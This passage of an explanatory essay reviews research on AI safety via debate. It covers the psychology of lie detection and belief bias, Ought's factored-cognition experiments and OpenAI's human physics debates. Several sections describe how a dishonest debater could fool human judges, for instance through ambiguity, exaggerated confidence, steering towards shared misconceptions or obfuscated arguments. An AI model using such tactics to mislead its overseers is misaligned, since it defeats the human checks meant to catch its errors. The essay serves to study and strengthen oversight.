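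These advantages have limits. A filter that removes bad judges may also remove people with a particular outlook. The rules that work best for human debaters may also not be best for AI debaters, whose strengths and weaknesses will differ.

The most serious worry is that experiments have to test judges against debaters who play as well as possible. Researchers must train the debaters before testing the judges, and if they change the task, they may have to train new ones. Even trained debaters may miss a better strategy. The results are most misleading when only the liars are weak. Most experts have practised explaining the truth, not inventing consistent falsehoods, so honesty may win only because they lie badly. Irving and Askell mainly feared this kind of error, where an experiment makes a method look effective when it is not.

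They expected failures to be easier to believe than successes. If an amateur liar can fool a judge, a trained AI system probably can too. But a failure can also mislead. In the debate about P and BPP, the liar won because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater could have cleared up, so the result was stronger evidence against that format than against human judges.

Irving and Askell also warned that training might require several million brief interactions, such as judging a debate, or even tens of millions. Askell explained the figure by pointing to how much data machine learning needed, such as the nearly five million games of Go that the program AlphaGo Zero played in training. The work might be spread over anywhere from a few thousand people to tens of thousands. If 10,000 people shared 10 million interactions, each would do 1,000. That would take each person 250 hours at 15 minutes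 per interaction, the lower end of what the pilot allowed for judging a transcript, or about 17 hours at one minute per interaction.

That estimate is for producing training data, and research on judges needs far fewer people. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 507.

### What changed once AI could debate

AI systems can now play the roles that Irving and Askell gave to people. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides instead of using human debaters. The main reason for using human debaters was that AI was too weak to take part, and this is no longer true for ordinary debates.

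Reluctance to lie is still a problem, because developers train these models to be truthful. Carro and colleagues worried that the two debaters would drift towards the same position in different words, so they told each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned side. They did not train the debaters to beat the judges. As they acknowledge, their results describe how judges handle typical arguments, not the most misleading ones a debater could find.

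People can still stand in for AI systems when a new method is too complicated for current models, as AISI proposes. But they cannot play every role. In a version of debate called cross-examination, for example, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. A person cannot play that copy because experimenters cannot restore a person to an earlier state.

The premises about human answers matter more than they did in 2019 because AI systems that could learn to exploit judges now exist. But in 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported that there was still little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight.

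### Social scientists or their methods

The claim about missing skills has some support. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and worked with other disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues linked disagreements about these studies partly to unfamiliarity with the methods. But a lack of time, money and access to participants hindered respondents most, and a machine learning laboratory could solve those problems without hiring a social scientist.

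Many of the necessary skills are also standard techniques that people from other fields can learn. Carro and colleagues showed each participant only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence later verdicts. When participants had discussed a debate in a group, the analysis accounted for their answers no longer being independent. Most of the paper's 17 authors list affiliations with computing or AI institutions, and two list neuroscience institutes, although affiliations do not show what people trained in. For *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran simulations, which indicated that 106 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48.

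Irving and Askell invited a wide range of people, including economists, political scientists and lawyers. Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, argued in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that the work they described called for a much narrower group, a few researchers with doctorates who had run many experiments on people and could also program. Gates guessed that zero to two such jobs appeared each year. One reader fairly objected that this confuses the number of jobs with the need for the work, but Gates was right about the skills. In her 2018 talk, Askell had asked for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists. She is a philosopher by training, and said that philosophy is "less useful for running social science experiments than you may think."

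The argument includes a smaller role for anthropologists and sociologists, because Irving and Askell mostly discussed the values of individuals rather than groups. Their own trust game shows the weakness of this approach, because if the right answer depends on what a community expects, somebody has to understand the community before writing the question.

The premises support hiring people who can design sound experiments on judges and who know what earlier studies found. Machine learning researchers can learn experimental design from a textbook or a collaborator. It takes longer to learn which mistakes people are likely to make and which apparent successes will disappear under a better test. The case for hiring social scientists, instead of borrowing their methods, therefore depends largely on how much psychologists had already learned about how people judge arguments and detect lies.

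## What psychology has measured about judging arguments and detecting lies

Psychologists had studied lie detection and the evaluation of arguments for decades before anyone proposed training AI systems through debate. Their experiments suggest that people can barely tell a lying stranger from an honest one, and that they rate arguments partly by whether they like the conclusion. People do much better when someone shows them a mistake they can check for themselves, and debate relies on this. But very few of these experiments had two speakers competing for a judge's verdict.

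### How often people catch a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting a little under a minute, and usually half were lies. The judges had no special training or equipment and could not check the facts. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

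The judges tended to believe people, accepting 61% of the true statements but catching only 48% of the lies. In 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements, police officers, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than other people.

There is also little evidence that a few people are unusually good at catching liars. Researchers occasionally reported accuracy of around 70%, but Bond and DePaulo thought this was most likely due to chance, because the scores came from short tests and from only some of the judges. Someone who judges each statement correctly 54% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 12 out of 16 right, so in a group of 41 such people, about three would look talented. Using a short test to pick good debate judges will have the same problem.

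A debate judge does have one advantage over the people in these experiments, which is being able to compare two speakers. Bond and DePaulo calculated a measure called d′ (d-prime), the gap between how honest truths and lies seem to judges, in standard deviations. The average was 0.24. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with that sensitivity who hears one truth and one lie should pick the truth with probability

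Φ(0.24 / √2) ≈ 57%

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. So the comparison helps, but only by a few percentage points. To do much better, the judge needs evidence or arguments that bear on the disputed point.

### Truth-default theory

In 2014, the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposed truth-default theory to explain these results. In his account, people presume that what they hear is honest, usually without considering the alternative, and begin to doubt it only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive for lying. Levine considers this habit sensible. Most people tell the truth most of the time, and a small number of people tell most of the lies, so the presumption is usually correct. It also saves people from checking everything they hear, though it means they miss some lies.

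Accuracy therefore depends on how common lies are:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's figures, judges would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, but 48% of the time if every statement were a lie. An experiment with equal numbers of truths and lies may therefore underestimate people's accuracy in ordinary life and overestimate their accuracy against a source that usually deceives them.

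This habit is more dangerous when a person rates the answers of a single AI system, or hears one adviser in consultancy, than in debate. Two debaters who contradict each other can't both be right, and the judge knows that each wants to win. But suspicion alone doesn't help much. Across the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, the groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths, which suggests they were more suspicious rather than better at telling the two apart.

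Levine expects real improvements in lie detection to come from attending to what people say rather than how they say it. A listener can compare a claim with known facts or ask questions that a liar will struggle to answer. This fits earlier research, cited by Bond and DePaulo, that asked people about lies in their own lives. People rarely said they had noticed a lie from the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. In a debate, the opposing debater is a third party with a reason to produce the evidence immediately.

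### Why a written debate loses little

AI debaters usually communicate in writing, so the judge cannot listen for a nervous voice or watch for a shifty expression. This matters less than many people would expect. Avoiding eye contact is not a sign of lying, although Levine (2018) notes that people around the world believe it is. Most other signs are nearly useless too. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was 0.10 standard deviations, so small that the two groups overlap almost completely.

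People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and found that weak signs were the bigger obstacle. This suggests that teaching people what to look for would bring only modest gains.

Bond and DePaulo's results support the same conclusion. Judges who read transcripts were about as accurate as those who heard a recording or watched a video with sound. Only judges who watched a silent video, which showed the speaker's behaviour but gave them no words, did clearly worse. People who talked with the speaker were more inclined to believe them than onlookers were, but were not significantly better at telling lies from truths. Letting a debate judge ask questions may therefore increase trust without increasing accuracy,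 unless the answers include something the judge can check.

The amount of detail in a statement does seem to be a useful sign of whether it is true. In nine experiments, Verschuere and colleagues asked people to assess statements about what someone had recently been doing. Those who used their own judgement could not tell lies from truths. Others judged only how detailed each statement was, and gave clearly higher ratings to the true ones. In the last experiment, with 405 participants, people who considered only detail were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for those who considered detail and three other signs. In another experiment, four interviewers classified 79% of 44 interviewees correctly by believing anyone who scored at least six out of ten for detail.

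Judging honesty by how detailed a statement is would be risky in a debate. The rule works because an honest person can describe a real memory, while a liar has to invent one. Verschuere and colleagues warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. A language model can invent details easily, and training it against a judge who rewards detail would teach it to do so.

### How beliefs affect the evaluation of arguments

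Debate judges have to assess arguments as well as honesty. The classic experiments on this use syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Here is an invalid one: all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge only whether conclusions followed from their premises. People accepted these proportions:

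| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

On average, people were 47 percentage points more likely to accept an argument if its conclusion was believable, and 32 points more likely if its logic was valid. This is belief bias, which Irving and colleagues had worried about when they proposed debate. Validity also made less difference when people already believed the conclusion (18 points, compared with 46 when they did not), which would help a liar whose answer sounds plausible. People may see no reason to check an argument when they already believe its conclusion.

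In a 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found a similar bias in how people evaluate evidence. They recruited 48 students, half in favor of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for some students, so the same method supported deterrence for some and contradicted it for others. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their own view was more convincing and better conducted, a pattern called biased assimilation.

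The students also reported that their views had become more extreme after they read the mixed evidence. That result is less secure, because Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their views had changed instead of comparing measurements from before and after. Later researchers who compared such measurements directly often found no such change. The bias in rating evidence has held up better and is more relevant to a judge who has to decide which debater argued well.

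Recent experiments have used arguments more like those that people meet online. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, whose research on the subject appeared in *Cognition* in 2026, asked people how strongly they believed political claims, then asked them to rate arguments for or against those claims. In an early experiment, the effect of prior belief was about 2.5 times that of argument quality. A follow-up, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), clarifies what such a comparison means.

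The follow-up analysed answers from 152 Americans about eight topics, including abortion and gun control. Every argument was 75 words long. Some gave good evidence, some contained a statement that contradicted their conclusion, and some relied mainly on the agreement of a well-known person or organisation. On a six-point scale, people rated the good arguments 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above the appeals to authority. Ratings differed by about 1.95 points between the two ends of the seven-point belief scale.

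Belief therefore outweighed quality only for people with strong views. Suppose a judge reads a good argument for the true answer and an appeal to authority for the false one. A neutral judge would rate the good argument 1.45 points higher. Each step from neutral towards believing the false answer shrinks that lead by about 0.65 points, because the judge rates the appeal to authority higher and the good argument lower. A judge two steps from neutral would still slightly prefer the good argument, but one three steps away, at the end of the scale, would prefer the appeal to authority by half a point. This estimate is rough because participants rated one argument per topic and never chose between two.

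Deans-Browne and colleagues also found no sign that the advantage of good arguments over bad ones depended on whether people liked the conclusion. An honest debater who argues better should therefore gain something even with a judge who dislikes their conclusion, though perhaps not enough to win.

The same pattern appears on other subjects. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes towards immigrants.

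Relying on prior beliefs is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows a subject well is right to be suspicious of a clever argument for a conclusion that is almost certainly false. This counted as an error in the syllogism experiments because participants had to judge the logic alone, but a debate judge has to decide which answer is true. Accurate prior beliefs help the judge do this, but wrong ones do harm if the judge holds them too firmly to accept a good rebuttal. Carro and colleagues' experiment showed that human judges do not always hold them that firmly.

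### Why people may be better at judging other people's arguments

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which is more hopeful for debate. They argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, both to persuade others and to decide when to believe them. On this view, people reason badly alone because they look for support for what they already think and don't examine that support closely. The theory predicts that they will be more demanding when someone else is trying to convince them.

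The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule does not say that even numbers appear only with vowels. Most people choose the 4 and overlook the 7.

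David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 students in 1998. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 15 of the 20 groups of five or six students (75%). If 9% of students could solve it alone, only about 40% of the groups would have contained such a student. In many of the others, the students must have worked out the answer together rather than copying it from a member who already knew it. There were few groups, but the difference was very large.

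Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the theory more directly in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their reasons. The researchers later showed them some of their own answers and reasons as if they were another participant's. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. Since the arguments were the same, believing that someone else had written them made people more critical and more accurate.

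These findings seem to conflict with biased assimilation, but the tasks were very different. Few people care which card to turn over, and anyone can see why the 7 matters once someone explains it. The students in the death-penalty experiment had strong views and no similarly clear way to check them. Patrick Laughlin's research on groups, much of it from the 1980s, found a similar difference. One member with the right answer can usually persuade the rest if it is easy to show that the answer is correct. Otherwise, the group tends to follow the view most members started with.

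Debate is meant to turn difficult questions into ones whose answers are easy to demonstrate. The quantum computing transcript ended with sums that a layperson could do, so its judges were in much the same position as the students looking at the cards. For a question that can't be reduced to a simple check, Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment is probably the better guide.

### Training and selecting judges

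The Good Judgment Project, which Irving and Askell used as their model for "superjudges," found talented forecasters and also measured the effects of training. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive either training in estimating probabilities or no training. The training took less than an hour and covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past and averaging several estimates. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, trained forecasters had Brier scores between 6% and 11% better than untrained ones. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

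This improvement is good for an hour's work, but modest. The project found its superforecasters by selection, taking roughly the top 2% of participants after a year of scored questions. Choosing debate judges this way would take a lot of time. Suppose one judge is right 70% of the time and another 60%. If each judges 100 debates, the difference between their scores has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, so the weaker judge will sometimes score higher. At 15 minutes per debate, even this test takes 25 hours per judge.

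Argument mapping, or diagramming how the claims in an argument support each other, has produced larger gains. In 2018, Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues reported on a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. If improvements follow a normal distribution, the average seminar student improved more than about three-quarters of the comparison group did.

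It is hard to know how much of this came from the maps, because the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random and the students also received individual feedback every week. The test questions were short passages with agreed answers, written by people with no interest in misleading the reader. A debate map would show the judge which points a debater had left unanswered, but the judge would still have to recognise a false premise that fit neatly into the map.

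### Combining several judges

Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much. If seven people vote independently and each has probability p of being right, the probability that at least four are right is

35p⁴(1−p)³ + 21p⁵(1−p)² + 7p⁶(1−p) + p⁷

The coefficients 35, 21 and 7 are the numbers of ways to choose which four, five or six of the seven judges are right. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the four terms are 29.0%, 26.1%, 13.1% and 2.8%, so the majority is right about 71% of the time. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 39% of the time, less often than a single judge.

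The theorem assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right on every question and that judges make their mistakes independently. Real judges share textbooks, news sources and intuitions, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is right 90% of the time on half of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the other half, where a common misconception favours the wrong answer. Each judge's average is still 60%. A panel of seven would be right more than 99% of the time on the first half but only about 13% of the time on the second, for an average of 56%. The panel does worse than a single judge, and adding more judges lowers its average further. A dishonest debater could exploit this by steering the debate towards the questions where the panel is right only about 13% of the time.

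The tendency to believe people, which makes lies hard to catch, causes a similar problem because majority voting would strengthen it. If seven people judged each statement independently, with the average accuracy Bond and DePaulo found for true statements and for lies, a majority would accept about 74% of true statements, compared with 61% for one person, but catch only about 45% of lies, compared with 48%.

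Discussion can correct a mistake that voting would preserve, but it also makes people's errors less independent. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported that having people talk in small, separate groups can preserve some of that independence. At a live event, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on an answer in groups of five. Averaging the answers of four groups gave a better estimate than averaging the initial answers of thousands of individuals.

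This suggests letting small panels discuss a debate separately and then combining their verdicts. But choosing between two debaters differs from estimating a height, because a choice is either right or wrong, while estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel out. Also, nobody in the groups was trying to mislead the others. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence from debate itself, finding that weighted voting gave human judges their highest accuracy, 65.3%.

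### When the persuader adapts and an opponent replies

These experiments don't measure how well people would judge trained debaters, because almost nobody in them was optimising arguments against the judge. The liars in Bond and DePaulo's data typically told strangers a single lie, without finding out which lies worked. Judges disbelieved nearly 40% of the true statements, so the honest speakers had not learned to be convincing either. The arguments about abortion and gun control were fixed texts, not adapted to the reader's views. An AI debater can learn from thousands of verdicts, so people may misjudge its arguments more often than they erred in these experiments.

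The experiments also lacked an opponent, so their error rates may be higher than they would be in a debate. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people rated inconsistent arguments 0.66 points higher than appeals to authority, and suspected that readers had overlooked the contradictions. In a debate, the other side could quote the conflicting sentences side by side.

A second death-penalty experiment suggests how much a prompt like this can help. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston told some students to be as fair as a judge or juror, but these students' ratings were still biased. Other students were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and this greatly reduced the bias. An opposing debater could ask the judge that question whenever it mattered, but a dishonest debater could also use it to make the judge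 doubt a correct belief.

The students who solved the card puzzle together could challenge each other's reasoning, but they all wanted the right answer. If one student in each group had stood to win a prize for getting the others to choose the 4, fewer groups might have solved it.

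## Experiments with people in every role at Ought and OpenAI, 2018 to 2020

Two organisations ran experiments in which people played both the AI systems and the judge. Ought, a small non-profit, began in 2018, before *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* appeared. A team at OpenAI that included Irving followed in the second half of 2019. The dishonest players faced an opponent and could learn what fooled the judge, unlike the liars in most deception studies. Neither organisation found rules under which honest players reliably won, and the OpenAI team found a weakness in debate that even a perfect judge would not remove.

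### Splitting problems among people

Ought studied factored cognition, in which a group solves a hard problem although each member sees only a small part of it. In an example Ought used later, a group must determine whether a medical study was double-blind. One person might only check whether a single paragraph mentions a placebo, and others combine the answers. Iterated amplification depends on dividing work this way. Debate relies on something similar, since the judge rules on one small disputed point without understanding the whole subject.

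By July 2018, Ought had run only informal tests with one person at a time (Ought, 2018). By December, it had held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A web app called Mosaic showed each person one piece of the problem, usually for 90 seconds. Questions that take one reader five to ten minutes needed at least an hour or two of group work, so the groups finished only a few. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, acknowledged that these early participants knew the theory behind the research.

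From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that require a short program. Each person spent ten minutes on a puzzle, then passed the notes and code to somebody new. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*).

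This result is weaker evidence against splitting up work than it seems. In an earlier count, Ought found 281 turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem received 70 minutes of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, and they expected the relay to be much slower. Fifteen problems got five turns or fewer. Some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and nobody rigorously compared the relay with solo work.

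The longest relay took 41 players almost seven hours, and it probably failed because of one faulty line of code that none of them found in their ten minutes. A participant later recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step. Factored cognition needs every step to be self-contained, and this participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job of that kind, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

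### Judging arguments one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought began asking groups to evaluate answers instead of producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives three reasons for the change: checking an answer is often easier than finding one, splitting up any interesting task took a huge number of steps, and a way of choosing the better of two answers can supply the reward that AI training needs.

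The new experiments were close to debate. Two experts read a review of a music album and gave different answers to a question about it, one honest and the other an attempt to pass off a wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to read the whole review, and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer, and so on until a judge could decide without asking anything. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review.

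Over more than two months, 22 people worked on one of these trees of questions, which grew to 42 questions without producing an answer. In response, Ought had the two experts agree on a single path to explore, which is how debate keeps a large argument short. Ought had also expected participants to develop good questioning strategies as they tried to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game and its album reviews. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably identify the honest answer.

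*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a simpler experiment without the questioning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each backed by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the case and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the main claim counted as true only if every step passed.

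The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full cases, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (69%). It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

However, Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. A simpler case, with quotations but no smaller claims, reached 65%, so the experiment did not show that dividing an argument further helps.

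The requirement that every step pass also becomes harder to meet as arguments grow. These cases had about four steps each. If judges pass a sound step 80% of the time and make their errors independently, they will accept a sound four-step case with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, close to the 42% of true claims that the method accepted. Ought hoped to reach five layers, which would contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps if each claim split into three. Even judges who pass 99% of sound steps would then accept only 0.99¹²¹ ≈ 30% of true claims.

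The judges made some of the mistakes psychologists would have predicted. They leaned towards believing most steps, even when the claim was false. They also overlooked missing evidence. In one case, several smaller claims about a film banned in China seemed to show that its reviewer was glad the film's political message had spread around the world. The reviewer was actually pleased by the spread of its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not explain this, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

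### Why Ought built a research tool

Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and built Elicit, at first a tool for making forecasts and later an assistant for finding and reading research papers. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that human work is too expensive to make good reasoning widely available, so machines have to do more of it. It also presents forecasting as a way to test unproven methods such as factored cognition and debate. In 2022, Ought said that building a product gave it better feedback, and that its approach needed users who wanted to solve hard problems and cared about reasoning well. Elicit has since become a separate company, according to the technology podcast Latent Space.

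These reasons are about cost and feedback. Ought did not announce that factored cognition had failed, and its experiments were too inconclusive to support that conclusion.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

The OpenAI team, called Reflection-Humans, wanted rules under which a layperson could get correct answers from a physicist instead of answers that only look good. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Long Ouyang and Irving were the other main researchers.

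They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need clear concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

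The team first planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, much like the later consultancy baseline. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

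Barnes and colleagues then replaced the baselines with a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They reasoned that debate needs honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, and a large advantage is also quicker to test for. Even 20 debates could rule out an accuracy of 60%, because judges that accurate would get 18 or more right only about 0.4% of the time. An experiment would need almost 1,500 judgements in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65%.

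From then on, the team mostly ran debates among its own members and contractors, changing the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. The table combines the main problems from 2019 with those that Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered away from weak points | Each round covers one disputed claim from the round before, and the last round decides the debate |
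| The debater who framed the problem first had an advantage | Both debaters present a case, and attack the other's, at the same time |
| Debaters changed what a vague statement meant | Cross-examination |
| True claims added up to a misleading impression | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater could keep returning to the same question | Choosing the topic of the next round costs part of a debater's score |
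| Exaggerated confidence won debates | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

The last change is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score also takes into account how much higher that probability was. The dishonest debater now gains ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 5.3 when it is false. On average that comes to

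0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09

so exaggeration no longer pays.

### What cross-examination was meant to fix

Ambiguity became a serious problem once debaters had to settle a single claim in about 250 characters. In one debate, the dishonest debater said that when the air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, it displaces more water and the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they do not. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made it true.

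To remove that choice, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent. The copy is saved when the opponent makes the statement and has no information about which step will be attacked, so it cannot tailor its answer. If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

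The team devised substitutes for the saved copy that human debaters could use. In one, the debaters told each other in advance how they would answer. If an answer still surprised them, they could go back and replay the debate from that point, which worked only if both played in good faith. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question. The team had not yet tested this second method when it published the rules.

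In theory, cross-examination greatly extends the range of problems debate can solve, from PSPACE to NEXP, if the debaters are perfect and the judge never errs. NEXP includes problems whose solutions would be far too long to write down. The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several examples, but they gave no win rates.

### Obfuscated arguments

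Barnes ran into a different problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was fairly sure the dishonest argument was wrong, because it implied that somebody could build a perpetual motion machine, but could not find the mistake. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that dishonest debaters could often construct obfuscated arguments like this one.

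Their simplest example, slightly adapted here, involves a huge number that is the product of two primes. Alice falsely says that the number is prime. Bob knows that she is wrong, because a standard test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice then splits the range where the smaller factor would have to lie into two parts, and says that neither part contains a factor. One of these statements must be false, but Bob cannot tell which without factoring the number, which is too hard for him. Suppose Alice keeps splitting the range so that both parts always look equally likely to contain the factor. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of picking the right part ten times in a row is one in 1,024.

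Bob does not know which half to challenge here, as he always did in the prime-counting debate, which had the same structure. Even a judge who can check any single step perfectly will give the wrong verdict if nobody can say which step to check. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking 20 steps at random finds the error only 2% of the time. If 100 steps were wrong, the same check would find at least one about 88% of the time, so the danger comes mainly from long arguments that a few errors can invalidate.

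The judge cannot solve this by rejecting every argument the opponent distrusts, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile, and a dishonest opponent can always insist there is a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater presents a complicated case and the other doubts it but cannot explain where it fails.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect debate to fail on the factoring example itself. An honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test, so Bob's failure to find the error proves little. They worried more about the physics questions because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. A physicist may know an answer from experience with many similar problems, but explaining it in steps that a layperson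 can check may require a very long argument, and that experience may not help the physicist find an error in someone else's argument.

One reader suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could search the other's for mistakes. The reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write out. The theoretical guarantee likewise shrinks if the debaters can do only a practical amount of computing. It falls from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one party writes out a complete proof of practical length and the judge checks it using random choices. Later theorists tried to strengthen this guarantee, most directly with a protocol published in 2025.

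It remained unclear how often obfuscation would defeat debate in practice. Another reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. A physicist new to the arguments might have found some of the flaws quickly.

### How well the experiments worked as social science

The experiments varied widely in how much anyone else could check.

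| | Relay programming | Film reviews | Physics debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 103 volunteers, 40 problems | 49 claims, 2,722 judgements | Not reported |
| Comparison | No rigorous one | Judges who saw only the claim | Planned, then dropped |
| Preregistration | None reported | None | None reported |
| Published material | Summary and selected examples | Full dataset | Rules and selected arguments |

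Only the film-review experiment comes close to the usual standards, and Ought itself listed most of the experiment's faults. The instructions to judges changed during the study. The people who wrote the claims and built the cases were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Many participants judged several steps of the same case, so the 2,722 judgements were not independent. With only 49 claims, the 95% confidence interval around the 69% result runs from roughly 56% to 82%, and this doesn't account for the pass mark being chosen afterwards. Ought did take experimental method seriously. It had decided in 2018 to hire someone mainly to run experiments, and by October 2019 it had a review board of ten academics.

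After getting poor work from participants on Positly, another recruitment website, OpenAI's team accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This is a sensible way to find careful people who do not know the subject, though it makes the results less informative about ordinary raters.

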